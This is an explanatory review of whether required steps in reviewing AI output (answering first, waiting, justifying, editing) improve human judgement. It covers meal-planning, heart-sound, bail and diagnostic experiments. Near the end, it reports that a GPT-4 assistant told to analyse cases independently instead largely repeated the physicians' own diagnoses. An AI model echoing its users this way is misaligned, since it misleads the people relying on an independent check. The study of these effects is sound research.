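# Requiring people to edit, justify or choose among AI outputs: does it improve their judgement?

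## Required steps in reviewing AI output, and how their effect is measured

When an AI system suggests a diagnosis, scores a defendant's risk or drafts a report, a person often decides whether to use the result. Some organisations and researchers add a required step, which is anything the person must do, beyond clicking "approve", before accepting, rejecting or passing on the AI output. The person may have to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, write down a reason, or edit a draft. Researchers mostly use the term "cognitive forcing function", which covers any required step, delay or withheld answer meant to make a person think analytically.

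The EU's AI Act mandates human oversight as a main safeguard and expects overseers to stay alert to their own tendency to defer to the AI. But *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that the presence of an overseer does not make oversight reliable.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe a typical review task, in which a worker has to analyse a long file of product reviews. An AI system writes a plan and then a draft, and the worker judges whether the draft is ready to use. Suppose the draft reports that few customers mention the battery, when a third of customers complain about it.

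If the worker has to edit the draft, fixing that sentence means going back to the reviews and counting, but changing a few adjectives would also meet the requirement and leave the error in place. If the worker has to justify accepting the draft, looking for evidence might turn up the complaints, but they could also quickly type "reads well, covers the main themes" without checking. If the worker has to choose between two drafts, a disagreement about the battery shows them where to check, but they get no hint of the mistake if both drafts contain it. In an answer-first design, the worker reads the reviews and records a conclusion before seeing any draft. This probably gives the best chance of catching the error, but it repeats much of the work that the AI was there to save.

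### The mistakes a reviewer can make

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong, such as the battery claim. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives a more serious example, a doctor who wrongly accepts an AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Underreliance means rejecting a correct output or introducing an error into it, for instance by changing a figure that the AI had counted correctly.

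Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into commission, where people follow incorrect advice, and omission, where they miss a problem that the machine did not flag. The distinction matters when choosing a review step, because an editor can notice a false sentence about batteries in a draft but has no text to correct if the draft leaves out a safety complaint.

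Overreliance can occur without automation bias, since a reviewer may check an output carefully and still accept a wrong one. Rubber-stamping, a third problem, means completing the required step without examining the output, so that the decision is the same as it would have been without the step. It is hard to detect from results alone, because someone who rubber-stamps a system that is right nine times in ten will also be right nine times in ten.

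### Why forcing people to think might help

Required steps are usually justified by the dual-process account of reasoning, in which people think either quickly and automatically, using rules of thumb ("System 1"), or slowly and deliberately ("System 2"). Quick thinking handles most daily decisions well and makes up much of an expert's skill, but it also produces predictable errors. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied this account to AI advice. It argued that people rarely work through each recommendation, and instead follow or ignore the system based on a general view of its competence. This would explain why explanations alone often fail to reduce overreliance. A forcing function interrupts this habit when the person is deciding.

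Designers took the idea of required steps from medicine and aviation, where checklists are the familiar example. Medicine also uses diagnostic time-outs, which are deliberate pauses before settling on a diagnosis. *Cognitive forcing strategies in clinical decisionmaking* (2003) proposed that emergency physicians learn to catch their own errors by monitoring how they think. In *Cognitive debiasing 2*, Croskerry, Singhal and Mamede (2013) described forcing functions that range from strong to weak. A strong one is removing concentrated potassium from hospital wards so that nobody there can give it by mistake. Explicit "if this, then this" rules are weaker, and encouragement is weaker still. The cognitive versions depend on the clinician consciously applying them.

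Most required steps in AI review fall in the middle of that range. Software can require reviewers to type something before they continue, but it can't ensure that they think about what they type.

The medical evidence is weaker than the idea's popularity might suggest. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies in which interventions at the time of decision improved diagnosis more than training did. Croskerry and colleagues, however, call debiasing "an inexact science", and *Review of the Basics of Cognitive Error in Emergency Medicine* reports no strong evidence that pointing out error-prone situations and offering tools against bias reduces errors. The review describes techniques that lighten the mental load as more promising. *Guided Reflection Interventions Show No Effect on Diagnostic Accuracy in Medical Students* reports the experimental result stated in its title. *Diagnostic Reboot* describes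 an earlier trial in which a prompt to slow down, using the mnemonic "SLOW", also made no difference to accuracy.

The disagreement is partly about what causes errors. According to *The relationship between time to diagnose and diagnostic accuracy*, some researchers blame biases that come with fast reasoning, while others blame gaps in knowledge. A pause can help a physician who was hasty, but it does little for one who has never heard of the disease. It presumably also does little for someone reviewing AI output in a field they don't know well.

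### Changed decisions, accurate decisions and useful records

When people say a required step "works", they may mean that it changed what reviewers decided, made their decisions more accurate, or left a record someone else could use. Each of these claims needs separate evidence.

Seeing a recommendation can change people's decisions without making them more accurate. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports a bail trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. At randomly chosen hearings, a judge received a recommendation from a risk-scoring formula, either to demand cash bail or to release the person without a deposit. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of cases when the judge had not seen it and about 75.5% when the judge had, but the rate of wrong decisions did not change. The trial did not test a required step, but studies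 of required steps also need to measure accuracy separately from changes in decisions.

Studies may report agreement so often because it is easy to count. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews 22 experiments, of which eight measured how often people agreed with the AI and eight measured how often they switched to its answer. Neither measure shows whether people agreed or switched in the right cases. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) calculates how much accuracy can vary at the same rate of agreement. If an AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time, their joint accuracy can be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which third they reject.

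The usefulness of the recorded reasons is a separate question from the quality of the decisions. At two hospitals in Riyadh, prescribing software raised 4.4 million medication alerts over two and a half years, and staff overrode 95% of them. Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues (2022), in *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, examined the reasons physicians had to give. For 37.7% of the overrides, the menu entry was "no overridden reason selected". Of 13,461 free-text entries, 68% were nonsense such as "CCCC". When pharmacists reviewed a sample of 307 overrides, they judged 79% appropriate. The physicians seem to have made mostly defensible decisions but recorded almost nothing a colleague could learn from. The sample was small, though, and the alerts came from fixed rules, not AI.

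The comments clinicians type when overriding alerts can still help whoever maintains the alerts, even if writing them never changed a prescription. Aaron, McEvoy, Ray and colleagues (2019), in *Cranky comments*, read such comments and found malfunctions in 26% of all the active rules in their system. Strongly negative comments helped identify faulty rules, but the number of comments on a rule did not predict a fault. For *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, researchers collected 98 comments on a blood-pressure alert. Some physicians wrote that the patient could not tolerate the recommended drug, others that the decision belonged to a different doctor.

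### Fewer missed errors, fewer right answers

Reducing overreliance is different from improving accuracy, as the following example with invented numbers shows. An AI produces 100 outputs, of which 90 are right and 10 are wrong. A reviewer checks them, first without a required step and then with one, and fixes every error they catch.

| | Without the step | With the step |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs caught | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
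| Right outputs spoiled | 0 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Right final answers | 92 | 91 |
| Errors missed | 8 | 5 |
| Total cost, if a missed error costs 5 and a spoiled answer 1 | 40 | 29 |

The step reduced overreliance from eight missed errors to five, but it also led people to spoil four correct answers, so accuracy fell by one answer. Whether the step was worthwhile depends on how harmful each kind of mistake is. If a missed error is five times as harmful as a spoiled answer, the total harm drops from 40 (8 × 5) to 29 (5 × 5 + 4). The step breaks even when a missed error is one and a third times as harmful as a spoiled answer.

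This calculation leaves out the reviewer's time. At a ratio of five to one, the step saves 11 units over 100 outputs, so it is no longer worthwhile once the extra work on each output outweighs about a ninth of the harm from one spoiled answer.

The result also depends on how good the AI is. Write *p* for the share of outputs that are right, *c* for the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches and *s* for the share of right ones that the reviewer spoils. Final accuracy is then

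*p*(1 − *s*) + (1 − *p*)*c*

If the reviewer's habits stay as in the table and the AI is right 75% of the time, the step raises final accuracy from 80% to about 84%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, the step lowers final accuracy from 92% to 91%, and at 99% it lowers it from about 99% to about 95%, because the reviewer has very few errors to catch and many right answers to spoil. Real reviewers would probably adjust to a better system. Still, Buçinca and colleagues set their simulated AI at 75% accuracy, and a benefit measured at that level may not carry over to a system that makes far fewer mistakes.

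*Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports an experiment that found something like this trade-off. People who deliberated longer were better at keeping their own correct answer when the AI was wrong, but worse at switching to the AI's correct answer when they were wrong. The experiment did not assign deliberation times at random, so hard cases may explain some of the pattern.

It also helps to know whether a step makes people warier in general or better at telling good output from bad. In the invented example, the reviewer rejects nine outputs with the step, five of them correctly. Rejecting nine at random would have caught about one error, so the reviewer is clearly telling some of the bad outputs from the good. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) offers a way to separate the two effects. It considers only cases where the person's own answer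 differs from the AI's, and defines reliance as the probability of following the AI in those cases. It then calculates the payoff an ideal decision-maker would earn, and the payoff that decision-maker would earn if forced to follow the AI exactly as often as the real participants did. The difference is the loss from following the AI too often or too seldom. The rest of the participants' shortfall from the ideal payoff comes from following the AI in the wrong cases.

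Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which participants answered law-school admission questions with advice from an AI. Participants followed the AI somewhat too often, but this hurt their performance only a little. Nearly all the loss in performance came from choosing the wrong questions on which to accept its advice. A step that only made them more suspicious of the AI would have helped them little.

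### What a study has to compare

In the invented example, the AI alone gets 90 answers right, so review improves on the AI's answers with or without the required step. The example does not give the reviewer's score without AI. If that score were 80, the reviewer and AI together would do better than either alone, but if it were 95, it would be better not to use the AI.

A good study measures accuracy for the person alone, for the AI alone, and for the two together, both with and without the required step. Comparing the last two conditions isolates the effect of the step. The first two show whether pairing the person with the AI is worthwhile at all. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) names four possible results: augmentation when AI help improves a person's decisions, impairment when it makes them worse, complementarity when the pair beats both the person and the AI alone,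 and automation when the AI should do the job by itself.

Most research on people working with AI doesn't test the AI by itself. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on people working with generative AI. On average, people with AI outperformed people without it by 0.53 standard deviations. Only 171 of the results included a test of the AI alone, and in those, people and AI together fell 0.35 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone. The experiments varied so much that neither average predicts much about a given workplace. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), by the same researchers, covered mostly older kinds of AI and found a similar shortfall of 0.23. In that study, the combination did better than either alone when people were stronger than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger.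 In the latter case, a required step could improve on ordinary review and still leave the combination behind the AI alone.

In the bail trial, by contrast, Ben-Michael and colleagues estimated that the formula alone would have made more mistakes than the judge, mainly by requiring cash bail from people who would have caused no trouble if released without it. A court never learns what a person would have done under the decision it did not make, so the researchers could not know the judge's error rate with or without the recommendation. Random assignment let them estimate the difference between those two rates, but for the formula alone they could only calculate upper and lower limits.

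In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, participants gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, because researchers need that first answer to tell who changed their mind and in which direction. But answering first is itself a required step. If everyone in an experiment has to do it, no group reviews the AI's output in the ordinary way, and the experiment may understate what any further step adds. Buçinca and colleagues avoided this problem by having other participants answer the same questions without AI.

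Twenty of the 22 experiments also relied on lay participants or crowd workers, and Raees and Papangelis note that researchers have seldom tracked how reliance changes over time. A step that makes people think at first may become automatic after a few weeks, and a single-session experiment cannot detect that change.

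## Answering first, waiting or asking for advice: the meal-planning experiment

Later research on AI advice regularly cites the 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues as evidence that required steps reduce overreliance. The experiment supports that claim, at least for one half of its task, but it found no gain in accuracy across all the questions people answered.

### The task and the six designs

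Participants saw a photo of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something low in carbohydrates but similar in flavour. They chose the ingredient to remove and its replacement from separate lists of about ten options each. Someone guessing would pick the right ingredient to remove about 10% of the time and get both choices right about 1% of the time.

The researchers simulated the AI, scripting it to be right on nine of every 12 questions. When it was wrong, it missed the highest-carbohydrate ingredient in the photo and suggested replacing the next highest, which was already a low-carbohydrate food. Given a hypothetical plate of fish, salad and rice, it would overlook the rice and suggest replacing the salad. Its suggestion came with a list of the ingredients it had recognised, so anyone who compared the list with the photo could see that the rice was missing.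 The task therefore probably favoured forcing functions, because a few seconds of attention could expose the mistake.

The experiment compared six designs:

- **No AI:** participants had only the photo and the two lists.
- **Explanation:** the AI's suggestion appeared at once, with four ranked substitutes and an estimate of each one's carbohydrate reduction and flavour similarity.
- **Explanation with uncertainty:** the same, plus the AI's percentage confidence whenever it was unsure.
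- **On demand:** the suggestion and explanation stayed hidden until the participant clicked a button.
- **Answer-first:** participants made both choices unaided, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.
- **Wait:** a message said that the AI was processing the image, and the suggestion appeared after 30 seconds.

Buçinca and colleagues counted on-demand advice, answering first and waiting as cognitive forcing functions. Only answering first required participants to do something. They could ignore the button for requesting advice, or sit through the 30-second wait without thinking about the task.

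The researchers recruited 260 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks, and paid them $2.50 for about 15 minutes' work. They dropped 49 who kept choosing ingredients that were not on the plate, and another 12 who had seen only exploratory designs that the paper leaves out. Most of the remaining 199 were college-educated, and none needed expertise in nutrition. Each person answered 12 scored questions in each of two designs.

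### Better at catching errors, no better overall

The main analysis pooled the two explanation designs and compared them with the three forcing designs.

| | No AI | Explanation designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: found the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI wrong: copied the AI's ingredient | n/a | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: whole decision right | 18% | 3% | 9% |
| All questions: found the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |
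| All questions: whole decision right | 17% | 35% | 33% |

On the questions the AI got wrong, people working without it found the right ingredient 49% of the time, while people given its explanations did so 8% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. The forcing designs raised this to 27%, so people using them would still have done better on these questions with no AI.

Copying of the wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. Other mistakes barely changed, at 27% and 26%, so right answers rose by almost as much as copying fell. For the whole decision, the share of right answers rose significantly, from 3% to 9%, but the fall in copying, from 30% to 26%, was not statistically significant. The finding that forcing reduced overreliance therefore depends on the results for choosing which ingredient to remove.

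Buçinca and colleagues had also predicted that forcing would improve performance over all questions, but it did not. Neither the one-point gain in finding the ingredient nor the two-point loss on the whole decision was significant. Both kinds of AI help were clearly better than none, but the AI alone found the right ingredient 75% of the time, more often than people in any group.

### What forcing cost when the AI was right

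If forcing helped on the questions where the AI was wrong and made no difference overall, it must have hurt somewhere else. The paper's tables give results for wrong suggestions and for all questions, but not for right suggestions alone. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, a rough calculation can fill the gap:

accuracy when the AI was right = (accuracy on all questions − 0.25 × accuracy when it was wrong) ÷ 0.75

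For finding the ingredient when the AI was right, this gives an accuracy of about 72% with explanations, from (56 − 0.25 × 8) ÷ 0.75, and about 67% with forcing, from (57 − 0.25 × 27) ÷ 0.75. Over 100 questions, forcing would have gained about five right answers where the AI was wrong and lost about four where it was right, the same kind of trade-off as in the invented example of 100 outputs.

These are estimates, not results from the paper. They are based on adjusted means from a statistical model that accounts for each person having seen only some of the designs, and the figures for all questions have standard errors of about two points. The true loss could be close to zero or as high as ten points. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) nevertheless interprets the experiment in the same way, as showing that forcing also made people rely less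 on correct predictions.

As in the invented example, forcing would do worse overall than explanations if the AI were reliable enough. If people kept the same habits, the estimated gain and loss from forcing would cancel out with an AI that was right about 79% of the time. With one that was right 90% of the time, people would find the ingredient in about 66% of cases with explanations and 63% with forcing. The break-even point is very uncertain, but the experiment gives little reason to expect forcing to raise overall accuracy with a highly reliable system.

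### Which of the steps worked

The three forcing designs did not differ significantly from one another on any measure, but the groups were small enough that the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between answering first and waiting. The comparison of explanations with forcing used 663 answers to wrong suggestions. Each person gave three such answers per design, so each of the five AI designs had roughly 44 people.

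The question matters in practice because the steps take different amounts of effort and time. Answering first means doing the whole task unaided, waiting adds a fixed delay, and pressing a button adds almost no work. The researchers thought that people would form their own answer during the wait and then check the AI's suggestion against it, which would make waiting an informal version of answering first, but they did not test whether people did this. Other researchers have studied answering first among physicians, but the meal experiment can't show that it is the better choice.

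No participant in the experiment had to write a reason for anything or argue against the AI, so it is not evidence about whether written justifications improve judgement. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) nevertheless says the experiment showed that overreliance falls when users must explicitly consider why a suggestion might be wrong, and that stricter forcing improved decisions but reduced usability. None of the six designs asked users to consider this, and decisions improved only where the AI had erred. The confusion may come from the original paper's background discussion, which mentions asking clinicians to rule out an alternative diagnosis as an example of forcing in medicine.

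### What participants thought of it

Participants rated each design on a five-point scale after using it. They found the forcing designs more complex than the explanation designs (2.95 against 2.64), the only significant difference between the two. Trust was slightly lower with forcing (3.72 against 3.91), as was willingness to use the system often (3.62 against 3.78), but both differences could be due to chance. Participants rated the task as equally difficult with either type of design, and harder with no AI.

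The paper's abstract states the trade-off more strongly, reporting that people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. The evidence for this is mainly correlational. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when it was wrong, and people who found the task difficult did better. Those patterns may partly reflect differences between people, because someone who checks every suggestion will probably find the task harder and trust the AI less, whichever design they use.

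### Who gained most

Buçinca and colleagues also looked at whether forcing helped everyone equally. They measured participants' need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys effortful thinking, using four items from a psychological questionnaire. They then split participants into two groups at the median score.

With AI help, people high in need for cognition got 44% of whole decisions right, compared with 23% for people low in it. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the high group's share of right decisions from 2% to 11%. The low group's rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The researchers concluded that forcing could widen the gap between the two groups.

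That conclusion depends on which half of the task one looks at. When the advice was wrong, forcing raised success at finding the right ingredient from 8% to 29% in the high group and from 9% to 26% in the low group, and both gains were significant. The high group also had more copying for forcing to reduce. With explanations alone, its members copied the wrong ingredient 77% of the time, compared with 50% for the low group, whose members made more mistakes of their own. A significant gain in one group and a non-significant gain in the other does not establish that the groups differ, so the unequal benefit is better treated as a plausible hypothesis.

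People high in need for cognition trusted the forcing designs less than the explanation designs, liked them less and found them more complex, while people low in it rated both kinds about the same. The researchers suggested that people low in need for cognition might therefore accept stricter steps, and might benefit more from them.

### Adapting the help to the person and the case

The 2021 paper ended by proposing to use forcing only in the small share of cases where it was likely to improve the decision. A follow-up study, *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), tested a related idea and was published in ACM Transactions on Computer-Human Interaction in 2026.

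Participants had to decide which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person. For example, they chose between pilates, tai chi and yoga or running, dancing and rope skipping for a 31-year-old cook who wanted to become more flexible. A kinesiology expert had determined the correct answers. For each question, the software could give a recommendation with an explanation, an explanation alone, a recommendation on demand, or no help. It could not make participants answer first or wait.

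In the first stage, 142 people each answered 24 questions with varying kinds of help. The researchers then used reinforcement learning, in which software learns from a numerical reward which action to take in which situation. The reward for each question was

*r* = (1 − *λ*)*p* + *λd*

where *p* records whether the person answered correctly and *d* whether they later answered a test question on the same point correctly without help. Setting *λ* to 0 produces a rule that aims only at accuracy, and setting it to 1 produces a rule that aims only at learning. The software distinguished 64 situations, according to the person's need for cognition, their starting knowledge, their results so far on the point at issue, what that point was, and whether the AI's recommendation was right.

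Two further experiments, with 316 and 964 people, compared the rules with giving a recommendation and explanation every time.

| | Help adapted for accuracy | Recommendation and explanation every time | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, high need for cognition | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| Experiment 1, low need for cognition | 70% | 65% | 71% |
| Experiment 2, high need for cognition | 75% | 69% | 73% |
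| Experiment 2, low need for cognition | 77% | 67% | 73% |

Adapted help beat constant help in all four comparisons. In the second experiment it also beat giving explanations alone and choosing the kind of help at random. People high in need for cognition gained more in the first experiment, but people low in it gained more in the second, so the results don't consistently show that adapting the help favours those who already enjoy thinking. In two of the four groups, people with adapted help did significantly better than the AI alone, which no group in the meal experiment did.

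A major limitation, however, is that the software was given information about whether each recommendation was right. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues acknowledge that this is "not realistic" and say they did it to keep other factors from confusing the results. With only two options to choose from, the software could have used this information to score 100% without any human. Harvard SEAS, the university's engineering school, describes this input in its account of the study as the AI model's confidence. But a real system would have only an imperfect estimate of its own reliability, and the experiments do not show how much of the gain would remain with such an estimate.

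The accuracy rule mostly gave a recommendation with an explanation when the AI was right, and tended to withhold it when the AI was wrong. Accuracy rose because people saw less bad advice, and the researchers say the rule did not work by making people think harder. The rules for people high and low in need for cognition did not differ significantly. Most of the benefit seems to have come from adapting to the AI's errors, and little from adapting to the person.

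When advice was available on demand, people high in need for cognition clicked to see the recommendation 52% of the time, compared with only 21% for those low in need for cognition. For many people, then, an on-demand button works much like having no AI. In the meal experiment, people with the on-demand design may have copied fewer errors partly because they never looked at the wrong advice.

### Does thinking harder prevent overreliance?

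The later study also casts doubt on the theory behind forcing, which holds that people accept bad advice because they don't think about it. If so, giving an explanation without a recommendation should help, since people have to work out the answer themselves. But in the first experiment, when the AI was wrong, people chose the wrong exercises more often with an explanation alone (72% of the time) than with a recommendation and explanation (63%) or with advice on demand (58%).

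The second experiment tested this. Among people low in need for cognition, those who received only explanations learned more about exercise than those who also received recommendations, but they also relied more on the AI when it was wrong. They had apparently thought about the explanations and found them convincing. The wording may partly account for this, because each explanation described one exercise favorably and participants could have taken that as a recommendation. Still, getting people to engage with an AI's reasoning can make them rely on it more when it is wrong, if the reasoning is misleading but plausible.

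The rule aimed at learning was less successful. People learned more under it than under the accuracy rule only in the smaller experiment, and only if they were low in need for cognition.

### Tests in other settings

*AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, summarises two other studies relevant to forcing. In one, people relied less on incorrect AI answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least when they saw the complete solution. This fits poorly with the idea that withholding information makes people more careful.

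The other study is closer to a replication of the meal experiment, but it did not reproduce the result. It tried three forcing interventions with 373 participants who were judging the risk of violence in psychiatric cases. The interventions did not reduce the bias introduced by the AI's recommendations, particularly among people low in need for cognition. One possible reason is that participants had less to check the recommendations against. In the meal experiment, people who stopped to think could look at the photo and see the ingredient that the AI had missed, but a psychiatric case file does not show whether the patient will become violent.

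## Physicians who answered first while a heart-sound classifier failed

In the meal experiment, the AI made mistakes at the same rate throughout. A medical system may work well for months and then start to fail, for instance because a fault corrupts its input, and hospitals rely on physicians to notice. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians notice such failures and whether giving their own answer first helps.

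### Forty heart sounds in four blocks

The paper describes all 48 participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Another 19 were residents and 11 were experienced doctors. They listened through headphones to 40 recorded heart sounds, half of them abnormal, while a screen showed each sound as a graph. They had to classify each one as "normal" or "abnormal", with a recommendation from an AI system.

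The researchers told all participants that the AI had reached 96% accuracy in validation tests, but they had edited its recommendations so that it got steadily worse. It was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the graph also came from a different recording than the sound, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

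A random half of the participants, the AI-first group, saw the recommendation before they heard the recording. The answer-first group listened, classified the sound and rated their confidence, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. Everyone could replay a recording as often as they liked, and after every fifth recording they rated their trust in the AI. Participants got no feedback on the right answers, so they could judge the AI only against what they heard.

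### Overriding an AI that was always wrong

The physicians' accuracy with the AI's help fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%.

Because the AI was wrong on every recording in the last block, participants had to override it to be right. The AI-first group overrode it 65% of the time and the answer-first group 52%. Schlicker and colleagues had predicted that the answer-first group would override it more often.

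The answer-first group's first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks. In the last block, every first answer that differed from the AI's was correct, so participants who switched to the AI's answer always gave up a correct one. They evidently switched often enough to make their final answers less accurate than their first ones.

The gap between the groups in the last block is uncertain. A rough calculation from the published means and standard deviations puts it anywhere from 2 points in favour of answering first to 27 points against it. The significant result (p = 0.037) is that scores changed differently over the four blocks in the two groups. Averaged over the whole experiment, the groups scored about the same, so the answer-first group probably did slightly better in the earlier blocks. The experiment therefore gives no sign that answering first protected physicians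 from the failing system, and only weak evidence that answering first did harm.

Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) said without being asked that the system had become less reliable, three from each group. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, the number rose to 18, ten from the AI-first group and eight from the answer-first group.

### Doubting themselves before doubting the AI

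Schlicker and colleagues suggest that participants abandoned correct answers they had just recorded because they began to question their own judgement before they questioned the AI. In the answer-first group, confidence in the first answer was significantly lower by the third block, although accuracy had not dropped. Trust in the AI, which both groups rated, was not significantly lower until the fourth block.

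The researchers call this account tentative, and the evidence for it is weak. Over the whole experiment, confidence after seeing the advice and trust fell by almost the same amount, from 3.39 to 3.04 and from 3.40 to 3.03 respectively on a five-point scale. Participants also rated their confidence on every recording but their trust only twice per block, so a drop in trust would have been harder to detect and may have started earlier than it appears.

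Still, the account makes sense given what participants believed about the AI. Answering first shows a reviewer each disagreement with the AI, but it does not show who is right. If the reviewer is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, then the AI is right in a disagreement over a yes-or-no question with probability

*a*(1 − *h*) ÷ [*a*(1 − *h*) + *h*(1 − *a*)]

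Suppose a participant classifies 75% of heart sounds correctly without help (an invented figure).

| AI's accuracy | Disagreements per ten recordings | Chance that the AI is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 96% (as stated) | 2.7 | 89% |
| 90% (block 1) | 3.0 | 75% |
| 60% (block 2) | 4.5 | 33% |
| 50% (block 3) | 5.0 | 25% |
| 0% (block 4) | 7.5 | 0% |

A participant who believed the stated 96% accuracy had good reason to defer to the AI almost every time, but from the second block on this was the wrong policy. The only warning was that disagreements rose from about three in ten to seven or eight in ten, and anyone who trusted the stated accuracy would blame their own hearing for the increase. This self-doubt might explain why the answer-first group did worse at the end, since only its members had to record each disagreement.

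The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* describes one study in which telling clinicians how well a system performed increased their trust in it. A mammogram study summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that early success has a similar effect. In that study, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions from a simulated AI, followed by 40 suggestions of which 12 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, accuracy fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced readers and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers. Experience helped a good deal with mammograms, whereas Schlicker and colleagues found that it made no difference with heart sounds.

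### Other explanations for the decline

Every participant went through the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or harder recordings at the end could explain some of the fall in accuracy. Both explanations are less likely because the quality of the answer-first group's first answers stayed steady.

The mismatch between sound and graph is more of a problem, because a confusing graph may have made participants less sure of what they heard and so more willing to defer to the AI. The answer-first group's initial answers stayed accurate even with the mismatched graph in view, but the experiment cannot separate the graph's possible effect on deference from the effect of the AI's errors.

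Systems are also rarely wrong every time. Schlicker and colleagues expect real malfunctions to be subtler or intermittent, which would make them harder to spot. On the other hand, a physician at a bedside can examine the patient and look at other test results, whereas participants had only a short description and the recording.

The study had 24 people in each group, many of them students, so it cannot establish whether answering first is useful in general. But it shows that a group of medically trained people can form sound judgements and still abandon them for a broken system's answers.

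### Two standards for successful oversight

Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for success. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person would have done unaided.

In the first block, participants scored 81% and the AI 90%. In the other three blocks, participants beat the AI but did worse than unaided judgement. Beating the AI means little once it is failing, because in the last block one correct answer out of ten was enough to do so. The comparison with unaided judgement is more useful for testing a reviewer whose job is to catch failures.

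Compared with the AI alone, physician review lowered accuracy by about 9 points when the AI worked well and raised it by 58 when the AI failed completely. If those were the only two situations, review of this quality would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was failing completely for more than about one recording in eight. A hospital that could detect the failure some other way would have even less reason to rely on physician review. Schlicker and colleagues think that hospitals and developers, using tools that track a system's output over time, may be better placed than busy physicians to detect such problems. Having physicians answer first could help with this, since software could count how often their first answers disagree with the AI's.

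Even when an AI system is working properly, clinicians who use it can be more accurate than clinicians without it but less accurate than the AI alone. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, clinicians included the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with AI help and 37.2% without it, while GPT-5 alone did so 77.1% of the time.

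Other researchers define good oversight by its conditions instead of its results. Duke Health's *Comment* summarises a proposal that clinicians need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. Participants in the heart-sound study had unlimited replays and freedom to overrule the AI, but they lacked accurate knowledge of how well it was working.

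### Answering first when the advice is mostly good

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) examined the opposite situation, in which physicians made diagnoses with a chatbot that was usually right. The researchers gave 70 US physicians, nearly all in internal medicine, an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The physicians had to list possible diagnoses with evidence for and against each, choose a final diagnosis and propose next steps. Graders scored each answer on a 19-point scale without knowing which group it came from.

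The AI was a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the physician's and comment on the differences. The 27 physicians in the AI-first group could use it from the start. The 43 in the answer-first group began with ordinary resources such as Google and medical databases and wrote down their answers. They then pasted their answers into the chat and had to keep or revise them.

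The answer-first group averaged 75% before seeing the AI's analysis and 82% afterwards. The AI-first group averaged 85%, and the AI alone 87%. The 3-point difference between the groups was not significant, but the trial was only large enough to detect a difference of about 10 points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, though, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16). After consulting the AI, the answer-first group scored higher on those parts in 52 cases and lower in 12.

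The AI may be part of the reason. It received the answer-first group's answers along with the case and tended to repeat them, although it was instructed to ignore them at first. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent analysis for the answer-first group contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time. When the researchers compared the same physicians' diagnoses with the AI's analysis for the AI-first group, all three matched in only 3% of cases. Designers could avoid this problem by having the AI finish its analysis before it receives the physician's answer. The heart-sound study did not have this problem because its recommendations were fixed in advance.

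The AI's advice in the trial contained no planted errors, so the trial provides little evidence on whether answering first protects against bad advice. It mainly suggests that answering first can have a drawback when the advice is good. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a paper on AI-written explanations for radiologists, cites consistent earlier research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians who had not yet formed a hypothesis but did little for those who had.

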